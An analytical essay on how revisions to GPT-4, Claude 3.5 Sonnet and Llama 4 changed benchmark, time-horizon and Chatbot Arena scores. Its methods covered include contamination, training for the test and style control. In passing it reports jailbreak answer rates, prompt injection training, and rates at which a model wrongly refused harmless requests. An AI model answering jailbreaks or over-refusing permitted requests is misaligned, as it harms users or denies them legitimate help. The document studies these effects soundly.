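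| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |

In the last two rows, a lower figure is an improvement, because the model was not supposed to answer those questions. On the medical exam, 12.2% of the answers changed, about three times the drop in the score, so the update must have corrected some errors while introducing others. On 467 visual puzzles, the score rose by about 2 points, to 27.4%.

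The LangChain result is the most relevant to METR's experiment. The harness required each action in a particular format, which the March release often didn't follow. On one question about the political parties of two people, the March release found that both were Democrats, but the harness could not parse the reply and returned an error. METR's basic harness also read actions from text, so the March release may have lost points there for the same reason. If so, part of METR's 25 points came from the June update.

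The press mostly reported the declines, but James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

### The argument over behavior and capability

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the first version of the study with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, while fine-tuning changes its behavior, including which capabilities it shows on a given prompt. A lower score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a capability.

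Narayanan and Kapoor's best example was the test of prime numbers. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the score measured only how often the model answered "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March release called almost all of them prime and the June release called almost all of them composite. The apparent drop in accuracy was therefore mostly a change in which answer the model guessed. The March release did list the right divisors to check, but without doing any division, it declared that none of them worked.

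The revised test also included composites. The June release scored 51.1%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer on an even mix of primes and composites, while the March release scored a much better 84.0%. If the March release still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. Those composites may have been easier than the ones used by Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded every number with a factor below 30. Even so, their conclusion that the models were all "equally awful" at the task seems too harsh on the March release.

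The reply applies less easily to happy numbers, since a lucky default can't easily explain a score of 83.6%. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 19, which gives 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count such numbers, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised the March release's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the June release's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. The June release usually answered that there was just one happy number.

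Without the instruction to reason, the June release did slightly better than the March one. Nearly all of the decline came from how the two releases responded to that instruction. The first prime-number test showed a similar change, with the average reply shrinking from 821 characters to about 4. A model that stops writing out its working will do badly on problems that need it, even if it could still do each step. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. This could be checked by finding a prompt that made the June release write out its working on the happy-number problems and seeing whether its accuracy returned to about 80%. Using the same prompts for both releases was the right way to measure how behavior had changed, but it couldn't show whether the June release had lost the capability.

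The programming test is more clear-cut. Chen and colleagues submitted each answer to the judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, exactly as GPT-4 had written it. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June release added the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code, which made the program invalid. LeetCode accepted 26 of the March release's 50 answers and 5 of the June release's. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June release had 35 accepted answers and the March release still had 26. The same answers show a fall of 42 percentage points if the test requires the exact format, and a rise of 18 if it doesn't. The rise is about 1.9 standard errors, so it is only moderate evidence that the June release was better at programming.

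The formatting failure still mattered. Software that passed GPT-4's output straight to another program would have stopped working in June, and AI as Normal Technology concedes that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. Strict scoring can also make a small change look large. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer inside square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June release capitalized the first letter of the answer.

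Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study had not shown a loss of capability. Their stronger claim, that capabilities stay largely the same after pretraining, was more of an assumption. Their experiment tested it only on prime numbers.

### Time horizons for the dated snapshots

METR later estimated time horizons for some of the GPT-4 snapshots. For a model with a horizon h, the fitted probability of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t is

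p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is 50%. For GPT-4, β was roughly 0.75, which makes the curve quite shallow. If the horizon doubled from 3.5 to 7 minutes, the probability of success on a 3.5-minute task would rise only from 50% to 63%. A modest change in the success rate can therefore produce a large change in the horizon.

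METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives nearly equal time horizons for gpt-4-0314 and the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The original estimates were 5.4 minutes (interval 2.5 to 10.3) for gpt-4-0314 and 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16.1) for GPT-4 Turbo, an improvement of more than half. The newer estimates used 228 tasks instead of 170, many of them new or revised.

The new comparison may slightly favor the March release, which METR ran on its old testing software before OpenAI withdrew the model. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with that software and 6.0 minutes with the replacement. On the new tasks, the difference was only about a minute.

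METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a further correction, for a statistical mistake that tended to lower weak models' time horizons. After this correction, both GPT-4 horizons round to 4 minutes. The same analysis gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

None of these estimates includes gpt-4-0613, so they can't show what the June update added. Outsiders can no longer measure that themselves. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown dates as March 26, 2026 for gpt-4-0314 and October 23, 2026 for gpt-4-0613.

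## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its benchmark gains

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024 and an upgraded version on October 22. The name, price and speed stayed the same, and only the date in the technical name changed, from claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 to claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Many users called the new version "Claude 3.6" to avoid confusion. METR had access to the raw base model of GPT-4, but outsiders never had that access for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did publish the two versions' scores side by side on about twenty tests.

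### The old and new scores

The most prominent figure in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) is for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where the score rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. The table below adds other results from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. The last column shows what share of the June version's failures the upgrade removed, calculated as

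(new − old) / (100 − old)

| Test | June | October | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 33.4% | 49.0% | 23% |
| Anthropic's internal agentic coding test | 64% | 78% | 39% |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% | 16% |
| TAU-bench, retail customer service | 62.6% | 69.2% | 18% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.1% | 78.3% | 25% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 9.6% | 16.0% | 7% |
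| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.4% | 65.0% | 14% |
| MMLU Pro (questions from many subjects) | 75.1% | 78.0% | 12% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 92.0% | 93.7% | 21% |
| MMLU (an older, easier version) | 90.4% | 90.5% | 1% |

The three largest gains in percentage points were on agent tasks (the first three rows), while scores already above 90% hardly changed. But a model that scores 92% can gain at most 8 points, so points exaggerate the contrast. Measured by the share of failures removed, MATH improved as much as SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval came close, although it has only 164 problems and the gain amounts to about three of them. The broad knowledge exams, MMLU and MMLU Pro, improved less. On AIME, the upgraded model removed only 7% of failures, but the starting score was so low that it still rose by two-thirds.

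This pattern suggests that Anthropic concentrated its new training on code, tool use and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. It is also consistent with a change in post-training, because post-training adds few facts to a model. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the airline test has only 50 tasks and the GPQA gain is about one standard error.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic announced on the same day, scored higher than the June Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified (40.6%) but much lower on GPQA Diamond (41.6%). Since Haiku is smaller and did worse on science questions, its lead in repairing software probably came from better training for that kind of work. Its knowledge cutoff was July 2024, three months later than Sonnet's, so newer pretraining may also have helped.

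The upgrade made a few things worse. The score on DocVQA, which tests how well a model reads documents, fell from 95.2% to 94.2%. In a set of real conversations, the October version correctly refused 89.2% of toxic requests, down from 96.4%, though it also wrongly refused fewer harmless ones, 5.3% instead of 11.0%. Post-training often has mixed effects like these. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that fine-tuning a model to say "certainly" less often changes a hundred other things.

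### What Anthropic has said about the base

Neither the announcement nor the model card states whether the two versions share a base model. The card lists the same knowledge cutoff for both, April 2024, and the unchanged price and speed suggest a network of the same size. Anthropic also places both in the "Claude 3 family", but this is weak evidence of a shared base model because the family also includes 3.5 Haiku.

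Anthropic said little about what it had changed. It described the stronger results on its safety-related tests as consistent with better training and elicitation. It also mentioned training the model on prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Both remarks are compatible with an unchanged base model, but they don't rule out further pretraining.

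But when Fridman asked Amodei soon after the release what explained the new version's gains in programming, Amodei said the improvement was across the board: "It's in the pre-training, it's in the post-training". Taken literally, this means the October version had a different base, or at least an updated one. He had just been talking about the June version as well, though, so he may have meant the progress of the whole Sonnet line.

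When Fridman asked why Anthropic hadn't called the new version 3.6, Amodei said that a company can discover how to pretrain a better model of the "same size and shape" as an earlier one. He didn't say this had happened with Sonnet, but it would explain how a new base model could have the same price and speed as the old one.

Two years later, Kaplan published better evidence in the form of Anthropic's pretraining losses. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on the figures, gives nearly equal losses for the June version, the October version and their successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so a lot of additional pretraining on code would probably have lowered it. Anthropic therefore most likely built the October version on the June base with little or no further pretraining. This is still an inference, and Amodei's first remark is a good reason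 to doubt it.

### SWE-bench Verified and its harness

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each began as a GitHub issue reporting a bug or requesting a change. The tester gives the model the issue and a copy of the code from just before the developers resolved the issue. The model explores and edits the code, and can run its own checks. When it stops, the tester runs the unit tests (small automatic checks) that accompanied the developers' solution. The model has no access to these tests, and a problem counts as solved only if the model's code passes all of them.

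Human reviewers picked the 500 problems from a larger set to exclude those that nobody could solve from the issue alone. Anthropic still found solutions that fixed the problem but failed because they didn't match the original unit tests, and others that failed because of faults in the test environment. Such grading errors lower both versions' scores and probably have little effect on the difference between them.

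The October version solved 245 of the 500 problems, 78 more than the June version. Anthropic reports that it tested its models in the same harness, which had a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each attempt ran until the model ended it or used up its 200,000-token context. One successful attempt took 12 steps, while some took more than 100.

The harness was therefore the same, but Anthropic had optimized it for the October version. It put a lot of work into changing the tools to prevent mistakes that models made when using them. For example, models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so Anthropic changed the editing tool to accept only full paths. If some of these changes addressed mistakes typical of the October version, the June version may have scored lower than it could have. If a harness designed around the June version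 had raised its score to 40%, for instance, better training would account for 9 of the 15.6 points, and the rest would reflect a harness that suited the October version better.

Other results for the October version suggest how much test conditions can matter. On OSWorld, where a model operates a computer by looking at screenshots, Anthropic raised the success rate from 14.9% to 22.0% by improving the prompt and allowing 50 steps instead of 15. On SWE-bench Verified, AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* lists 53% for the October version, four points above Anthropic's figure. Either a different harness or chance could easily account for that difference.

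US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, compared the two versions more evenly. They tested both before the October release, using agents they had optimized for both, and gave each model the same number of attempts and messages. In one test, the models answered questions about DNA and protein sequences. The October version could not match human experts without tools, but with tools it did better than both the experts and the June version. This supports the view that the upgrade improved tool use in general, beyond the tools in Anthropic's harness.

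Anthropic also read the models' attempts at SWE-bench problems. The October version corrected itself more often and tried several different solutions, while older models tended to keep making the same mistake. METR had noticed a similar difference between GPT-4 Turbo and o1. If persistence explains much of the gain, the June version may already have been able to write many of the solutions it missed.

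### Time horizons, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR's tasks are a useful check because METR chose them independently of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* lists METR's time horizons as 11 minutes and 24 seconds for the June version and 20 minutes and 31 seconds for the October version, an increase of 80%. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the horizons were 19 and 30 minutes, an increase of about 60%.

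The error bars on a time horizon have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR (2026), so the intervals around the two versions overlap substantially. The ratio between the two time horizons is more reliable than either figure alone because models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 according to Kwa and colleagues. METR warns against reading much into differences of 10 or 20%. An 80% difference is more likely to be real, but its size is very uncertain.

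METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. That is almost three times the October version's horizon, but the comparison is less clean. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason at length before it answers, so the computation per answer may have changed along with the training. The choice of testing software probably matters less here, since METR got 56 and 59 minutes when it ran 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks with two different sets of software.

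METR estimates that the time horizons of leading models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.9 over the 124 days between the June and October versions, close to the observed 1.8. Over the 249 days from the June version to 3.7 Sonnet, it would grow by a factor of 3.7, while the actual factor was 5.3. The comparison isn't independent, because METR probably used some of these same models to fit the trend. Still, if all three Sonnets share a base, Anthropic kept up with the leading models of the time, some of which had new bases, through post-training and longer reasoning alone.

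The improvement looks much smaller on a broader measure, Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the June version scores 130 and the October version 133. That three-point gap is about as wide as the interval Epoch AI gives for o3. The index also covers tests on which the upgrade made little difference.

### Leaked answers and training for the test

A model can score higher on a benchmark without a matching gain in skill if it was trained on the answers or on problems of the same type. SWE-bench is vulnerable to leaks because its solutions are public on GitHub and are older than April 2024. Both versions' pretraining data may include some of them. If the two share a base, this would have raised both scores and shouldn't explain much of the difference. A leak could account for the gain if the solutions got into the October version's post-training data, or if post-training made the model better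 at recalling solutions that the base had memorized.

Training aimed at the type of test is harder to rule out. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, between the two releases, and in October Anthropic described that benchmark and TAU-bench as new to its set of tests. Anthropic could have trained the June version on similar problems too, since the original SWE-bench had been public since 2023, but it had more reason to do so by October.

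Anthropic could measure the effect of such preparation by giving both versions the same extra training on GitHub issues and retesting them. If the gap closed, most of the gain had come from familiarity with that type of problem; otherwise, the upgrade had given the model something that this practice doesn't supply. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they have to rely on cruder checks.

One such check is whether models improve faster on a famous benchmark than on less familiar tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified scores doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Training for SWE-bench would produce this difference, but Kwa and colleagues also point out that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench problems seem to be too low. This makes weak models look weaker and the trend steeper, so the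 faster doubling is not good evidence of training for the test.

The same researchers also tested AI agents on changes to METR's internal code, which the models could not have seen in training. The agents did worse than METR would have predicted from how long its own maintainers took, but about as well as it would have predicted from the times of outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's time horizons assume a person with little background knowledge of the project, so the contractors are the fairer comparison. This is mildly reassuring about test problems leaking into training data, but the test involved few tasks and did not compare the two versions of Sonnet.

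For those two versions, the most useful evidence comes from benchmarks that Anthropic had little or no opportunity to prepare for. WeirdML, which tests whether a model can write machine learning code for unusual problems, came out in 2025, after both releases. Epoch AI lists 31% for the June version and 40% for the October version. The October version also did clearly better on METR's tasks, some of which are private. Scores rose from 28% to 41% on SimpleBench, which Epoch AI classes as a test of conceptual reasoning and which doesn't require the model to act as an agent. Leaked answers or practice on SWE-bench would not easily explain all of these gains.

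Most of the reported gain on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, disappeared when Epoch AI ran the test itself. Epoch AI measured 54% for the June version and 55% for the October version, while Anthropic had reported 59.4% and 65.0%. Different prompts could explain the discrepancy, as could sampling error, since the test has only 198 questions. Either way, Anthropic's reported 5.6-point gain is weak evidence that the model got better at science.

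### How general the improvement was

The uneven gains fit a wider pattern in Claude models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the research group's benchmark results, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The largest component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. The second gave positive weights to agent benchmarks, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Claude models took the top five places on this second component, with the October version of 3.5 Sonnet first and the June version second.

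The June version's high ranking suggests that Anthropic was already emphasizing agent tasks before the upgrade. The finding is fairly tentative because the second component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using scores from models with similar results, which may have made related models look more alike than they are.

The upgraded Sonnet improved on MATH but was still well behind two competing models. On the benchmark's hardest problems, Epoch AI measured an increase from 52% for the June version to 57% for the October version. Google's Gemini model of September 2024 scored 70% on the same problems, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89%.

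Epoch AI considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks usually rise together. One underlying ability may improve them all, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated skills at once. It considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the second, because Claude was strong at agentic coding but not exceptional at mathematics. If the second explanation is right, we can infer little from the gain on SWE-bench Verified about how much the same base model could improve in other areas without training aimed at them.

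The software gain is still real, because repairing software is valuable work and a model that can do more of it is more capable, even if its developer trained it specifically for that purpose. Amodei accepted that companies can game benchmarks, but he argued that reaching 100% on SWE-bench without training too narrowly for it would probably reflect a serious increase in programming ability. The objection applies more strongly to treating the 15.6 points as a measure of general intelligence.

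The reply depends on the test resembling the work, which it does only in part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. A project's developers could reject a solution that passes the unit tests. By their standard, the October version would probably have solved fewer than 49% of the issues, and its improvement over the June version could be smaller or larger than the benchmark shows.

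Anthropic also asked people to chat with both versions and choose the better one. They preferred the October version in 61% of comparisons on document analysis, 58% on creative writing and only 52% on coding. These conversations probably gave the model few chances to run code, find an error and try something else, the kind of work where the upgrade seems to have helped most.

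## Arena scores and what GPT-4's revisions gained

Anthropic chose the people who compared its two Sonnets, while Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) collects the same kind of comparison from the public. Arena's ratings are the main evidence of how much more people liked GPT-4's answers as OpenAI revised the model.

### From votes to a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. They filter out conversations that mention a model's name or its maker, since a voter who knows the model may judge it by reputation.

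A simple share of wins would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each AI model a single strength, R. On the arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The strengths come from a logistic regression. Each vote is one observation, with the two models as the inputs and the winner as the outcome. The regression finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

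With only two models, the calculation fits on one line. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the gap between them is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or 100 points. Other gaps convert as follows:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

These shares count each tie as half a win. A 64% share might be 54% wins, 20% ties and 26% losses, so people would still prefer the weaker model's answer about a quarter of the time.

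The formula also allows comparisons between models that were never paired against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should get 76% of the votes against C. This assumes that voters' preferences are consistent from pair to pair. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 15 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

The precision of a score depends mostly on the number of votes. When two models are nearly evenly matched, each additional point raises a model's expected share of the vote by about 0.14 percentage points. A score based on n votes therefore has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 1.1 points after 100,000.

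### The scores of GPT-4's snapshots

The site's first ratings used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline, though a fixed model snapshot doesn't change. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 and began to score GPT-4's snapshots separately.

The table covers five snapshots, the last three being versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The December 2023 scores come from LMSYS, and the March 2024 scores come from Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. The June 2025 scores, with 95% confidence intervals, come from a copy of the leaderboard in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025).

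| Snapshot | December 2023 | March 2024 | June 2025 | Lead over the original, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 (March 2023) | 1201 | 1185 | 1204 ± 2 | – |
| gpt-4-0613 (June 2023) | 1152 | 1158 | 1181 ± 2 | −23 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (November 2023) | 1217 | 1251 | 1267 ± 2 | +63 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview (January 2024) | not yet out | 1248 | 1262 ± 2 | +58 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 (April 2024) | not yet out | not yet out | 1274 ± 2 | +70 |

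By June 2025, each snapshot had at least 55,000 votes, so chance accounts for very little of these gaps. A 70-point lead means the last snapshot would get about 60% of the votes against the original. By comparison, the average score of the five leading models rose from just over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 in almost three years, according to Arena.

GPT-4's June 2023 update scored 49 points lower in the Arena than the March version. LMSYS was surprised by the drop and offered three possible explanations. Voters might really prefer the March version. The voters or their prompts might have changed after the site retired that version in late June. Or the comparison might be unfair because the March version had not faced models released later. LMSYS put the March version back online to collect new votes, and its lead shrank to 27 points by March 2024 and 23 by June 2025. About half of the original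 gap was therefore probably due to when people voted and which models they compared, while the rest remained.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) helps explain why the early votes were misleading. The study analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that didn't change. In the first months after May 2023, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points. If early voters favored strong models more heavily, they would have inflated the score of the March snapshot, one of the strongest models on the site. This is tentative because there were few votes in those months. In 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend, even though voters chose "both are bad" increasingly often. Comparisons between models were therefore fairly stable by the time GPT-4 Turbo was collecting most of its votes.

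The confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the original GPT-4 rose from 16 points in December 2023 to 66 in March 2024 and has hardly changed since. That rise is far too large to be due to chance.

The June 2023 update, which scored lower in the Arena, probably made GPT-4 more useful to some programmers and slightly less appealing to voters. According to Ben's Bites, OpenAI described that snapshot as having better support for function calling, which lets a model operate other software. Arena visitors had no way to notice this in an ordinary chat, but the June version got much better results in the LangChain harness.

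### Schulman's claim about post-training

In the May 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Patel said the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo score "like a hundred points higher" than the original, and asked whether post-training explained all of the difference. Schulman, the head of post-training, answered, "Yeah, most of that is post-training." He mentioned better data, more data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting data from its use. In his view, many such improvements are together equivalent to a good deal of extra computation.

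Patel's figure of a hundred points was somewhat too high. In late April 2024, a score table on Hugging Face showed the November snapshot 64 points above the original, and the April snapshot's lead eventually settled at 70. The gain over the less popular June 2023 version is 93 points, so Patel may have meant that comparison, or he may have been rounding. GPT-4o, which came out the same month as the interview, leads the original by 98 points, but it almost certainly has a different base. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists scores with style control, which adjusts for answer length and formatting, and there the April snapshot's lead shrinks to 41 points.

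It is harder to check how much of the gain came from post-training. The score changed by −23, +86, −5 and +12 points from one snapshot to the next. Nearly all of the improvement came with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, when the base model may also have changed. The cleanest same-base comparison is between the March and June 2023 snapshots, and the score fell between them. The January and April 2024 snapshots have the same knowledge cutoff, December 2023, so they may well share a base, but they differ by only 12 points, which corresponds to less than 52% of the vote for the April snapshot.

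The public scores therefore contain no large gain that we can confidently attribute to post-training, but they don't show that Schulman was wrong. He knew how OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo, which outsiders still don't know. OpenAI might have changed the base mainly to make the model cheaper to run, in which case most of the 86 points could have come from better post-training. However, Schulman was assessing his own team's work from memory, in answer to a leading question, rather than reporting a measurement.

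Later in the interview, he made a remark that complicates the claim. When there is only one number to improve, he said, pretraining and post-training can partly substitute for each other, and OpenAI had made a lot of progress on human preference through both. If they substitute for each other, the gain has no unique division between them. Suppose the new post-training would have added 50 points to the old base, the new base would have added 50 points with the old post-training, and the two together added 70:

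| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 1204 | 1254 |
| New base | 1254 | 1274 |

The new post-training adds 50 of the 70 points on the old base, which is "most" of the gain, but only 20 on the new base. Apart from the two corner scores, 1204 and 1274, these numbers are invented. OpenAI could fill in such a table by applying its 2024 post-training to the original GPT-4 base and entering the result in the arena. Without that experiment, "most of that is post-training" could be true when measured on the old base and false when measured on the new one.

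### Private variants and the best of several scores

A score can also rise because a developer tested many versions and published only the best one. Testing a single version is harmless. OpenAI did this in August 2024, when it tested a new version of GPT-4o in the arena for a week under the name "anonymous-chatbot", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024).

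In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the arena let some companies do this without announcing it as a policy. They collected random battles from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta tested its variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and had 16 more on the arena's separate vision leaderboard. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They couldn't see how Meta's private variants had scored, so they showed that Meta had an opportunity to inflate its scores but not how much it gained.

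A small example shows how much luck alone can contribute. Suppose a developer enters N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1200. Each measured score is 1200 plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s. The expected value of the highest score is

E(best) = 1200 + c_N × s

where c_N is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The developer's expected gain, in points, is then:

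| Variants | 1,000 votes each (s = 11) | 10,000 votes each (s = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 7 |

Singh and colleagues tested the two-variant case on the real arena by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had an interval of about 21 points on either side. With that much uncertainty, two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary.

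They also entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of a little over two standard errors, so voters probably preferred one to the other. Testing different candidates is closer to what a developer would do in practice, and it can produce larger gains. If the true scores of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant got 1,000 votes, the best measured score would be about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points would reflect a preference that continued in later votes, and the other 11 would be luck.

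The paper's own simulation is less helpful. Its reported gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the formula above, a 50-point gain requires measured scores with a standard deviation of 27 points, while a 100-point gain requires 65, which is implausible for versions of one model unless they are very different.

The arena's operators disputed the paper, arguing that developers should be free to find out which version people like best, and that a lucky score doesn't last because new votes keep coming in after the release. The example supports their second point, since the 11 points of luck would mostly disappear after another 20,000 votes. But the 35 real points would remain, and a competitor who could enter only one version would have no chance to gain them. Early rankings, which get most of the publicity, would also still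 include the lucky points.

Luck of this kind can't explain GPT-4's 70-point gain, since every snapshot has tens of thousands of votes. OpenAI may still have chosen each snapshot from several candidates because people preferred its answers, in the arena or in the company's own tests. Choosing the best candidate is arguably part of post-training, but it favors whatever voters reward, which isn't necessarily greater skill.

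### Training on arena data and the Llama 4 case

Developers can also train on the arena's prompts and votes. When a company runs its own model for the arena, it receives every prompt people send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

To see how much such data could help, they fine-tuned a model several times with the same amount of training but different shares of arena data. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult arena prompts on which another AI model picks the better answer. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no arena data and 49.9% with 70% arena data. Its results on other kinds of tests improved little.

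If voters agreed with the automatic judge and the opponent stayed the same, that change would correspond to a gain of about 200 arena points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a leading developer has already trained its models on plenty of human preferences and would gain less from arena data, and because an automatic judge's preferences may differ from those of visitors. Still, the experiment shows that training can greatly improve performance on arena prompts with little improvement on other tasks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained GPT-4's later snapshots on arena data.

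Meta provided the most famous example of a model tuned for the arena. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version Meta had optimized for conversation, but Meta released a different version for download. The arena's operators, then called LMArena, replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to please voters, and they changed their rules. They also published a collection of the experimental version's battles so that anyone could read the answers people had voted for.

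The downloadable version did much worse once it entered the arena. By June 2025, the only model that Cherry AI lists under the Llama 4 license, presumably the public Maverick, ranked 50th with a score of 1292 ± 4. With a gap of about 125 points, the higher-scoring version would be expected to win about 67% of the vote, but these figures are approximate because the two scores date from different months.

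Meta called both versions Maverick, so they probably share a base. If they do, differences in post-training produced a 125-point gap, nearly twice the 70 points GPT-4 gained between its original release and the April 2024 snapshot. That makes it more plausible that post-training could have produced most of GPT-4's gain. It also makes the gain less impressive, because Meta got its 125 points by aiming at what arena voters like. Meta never released the experimental version's weights, so outsiders couldn't give both versions the same tests to find out whether the experimental one was better at anything else.

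## How much of an arena gain is style

Arena voters may choose an answer because it is more accurate or useful, or because it is longer and neatly laid out. In August 2024, the site's operators introduced style control, which estimates how much voters favor length and formatting and removes that effect from each model's score. This gives a rough idea of how much of a revision's gain comes from presentation, but longer answers often contain more information, so the adjustment can remove credit for substance too.

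### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how the researchers added style to the regression behind the ordinary arena score. For each battle, they counted the tokens in both answers. They also counted the headers, lists and bold passages marked in Markdown, the simple code that chat windows turn into formatted text. They then turned each pair of counts into a relative difference:

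d = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

where f_A and f_B are the counts for answers A and B. Dividing by the sum makes the same gap matter less between long answers. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives d = 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02.

Next, they rescaled each difference so that z = 1 means one standard deviation across all battles. The regression then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

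Here β is a model's strength, and each γ measures how strongly voters favor one of the four features. The regression estimates them together. If every γ were zero, this would be the ordinary arena formula in different units, with one unit of β equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 arena points. Otherwise, β is the model's strength after adjusting for the four features.

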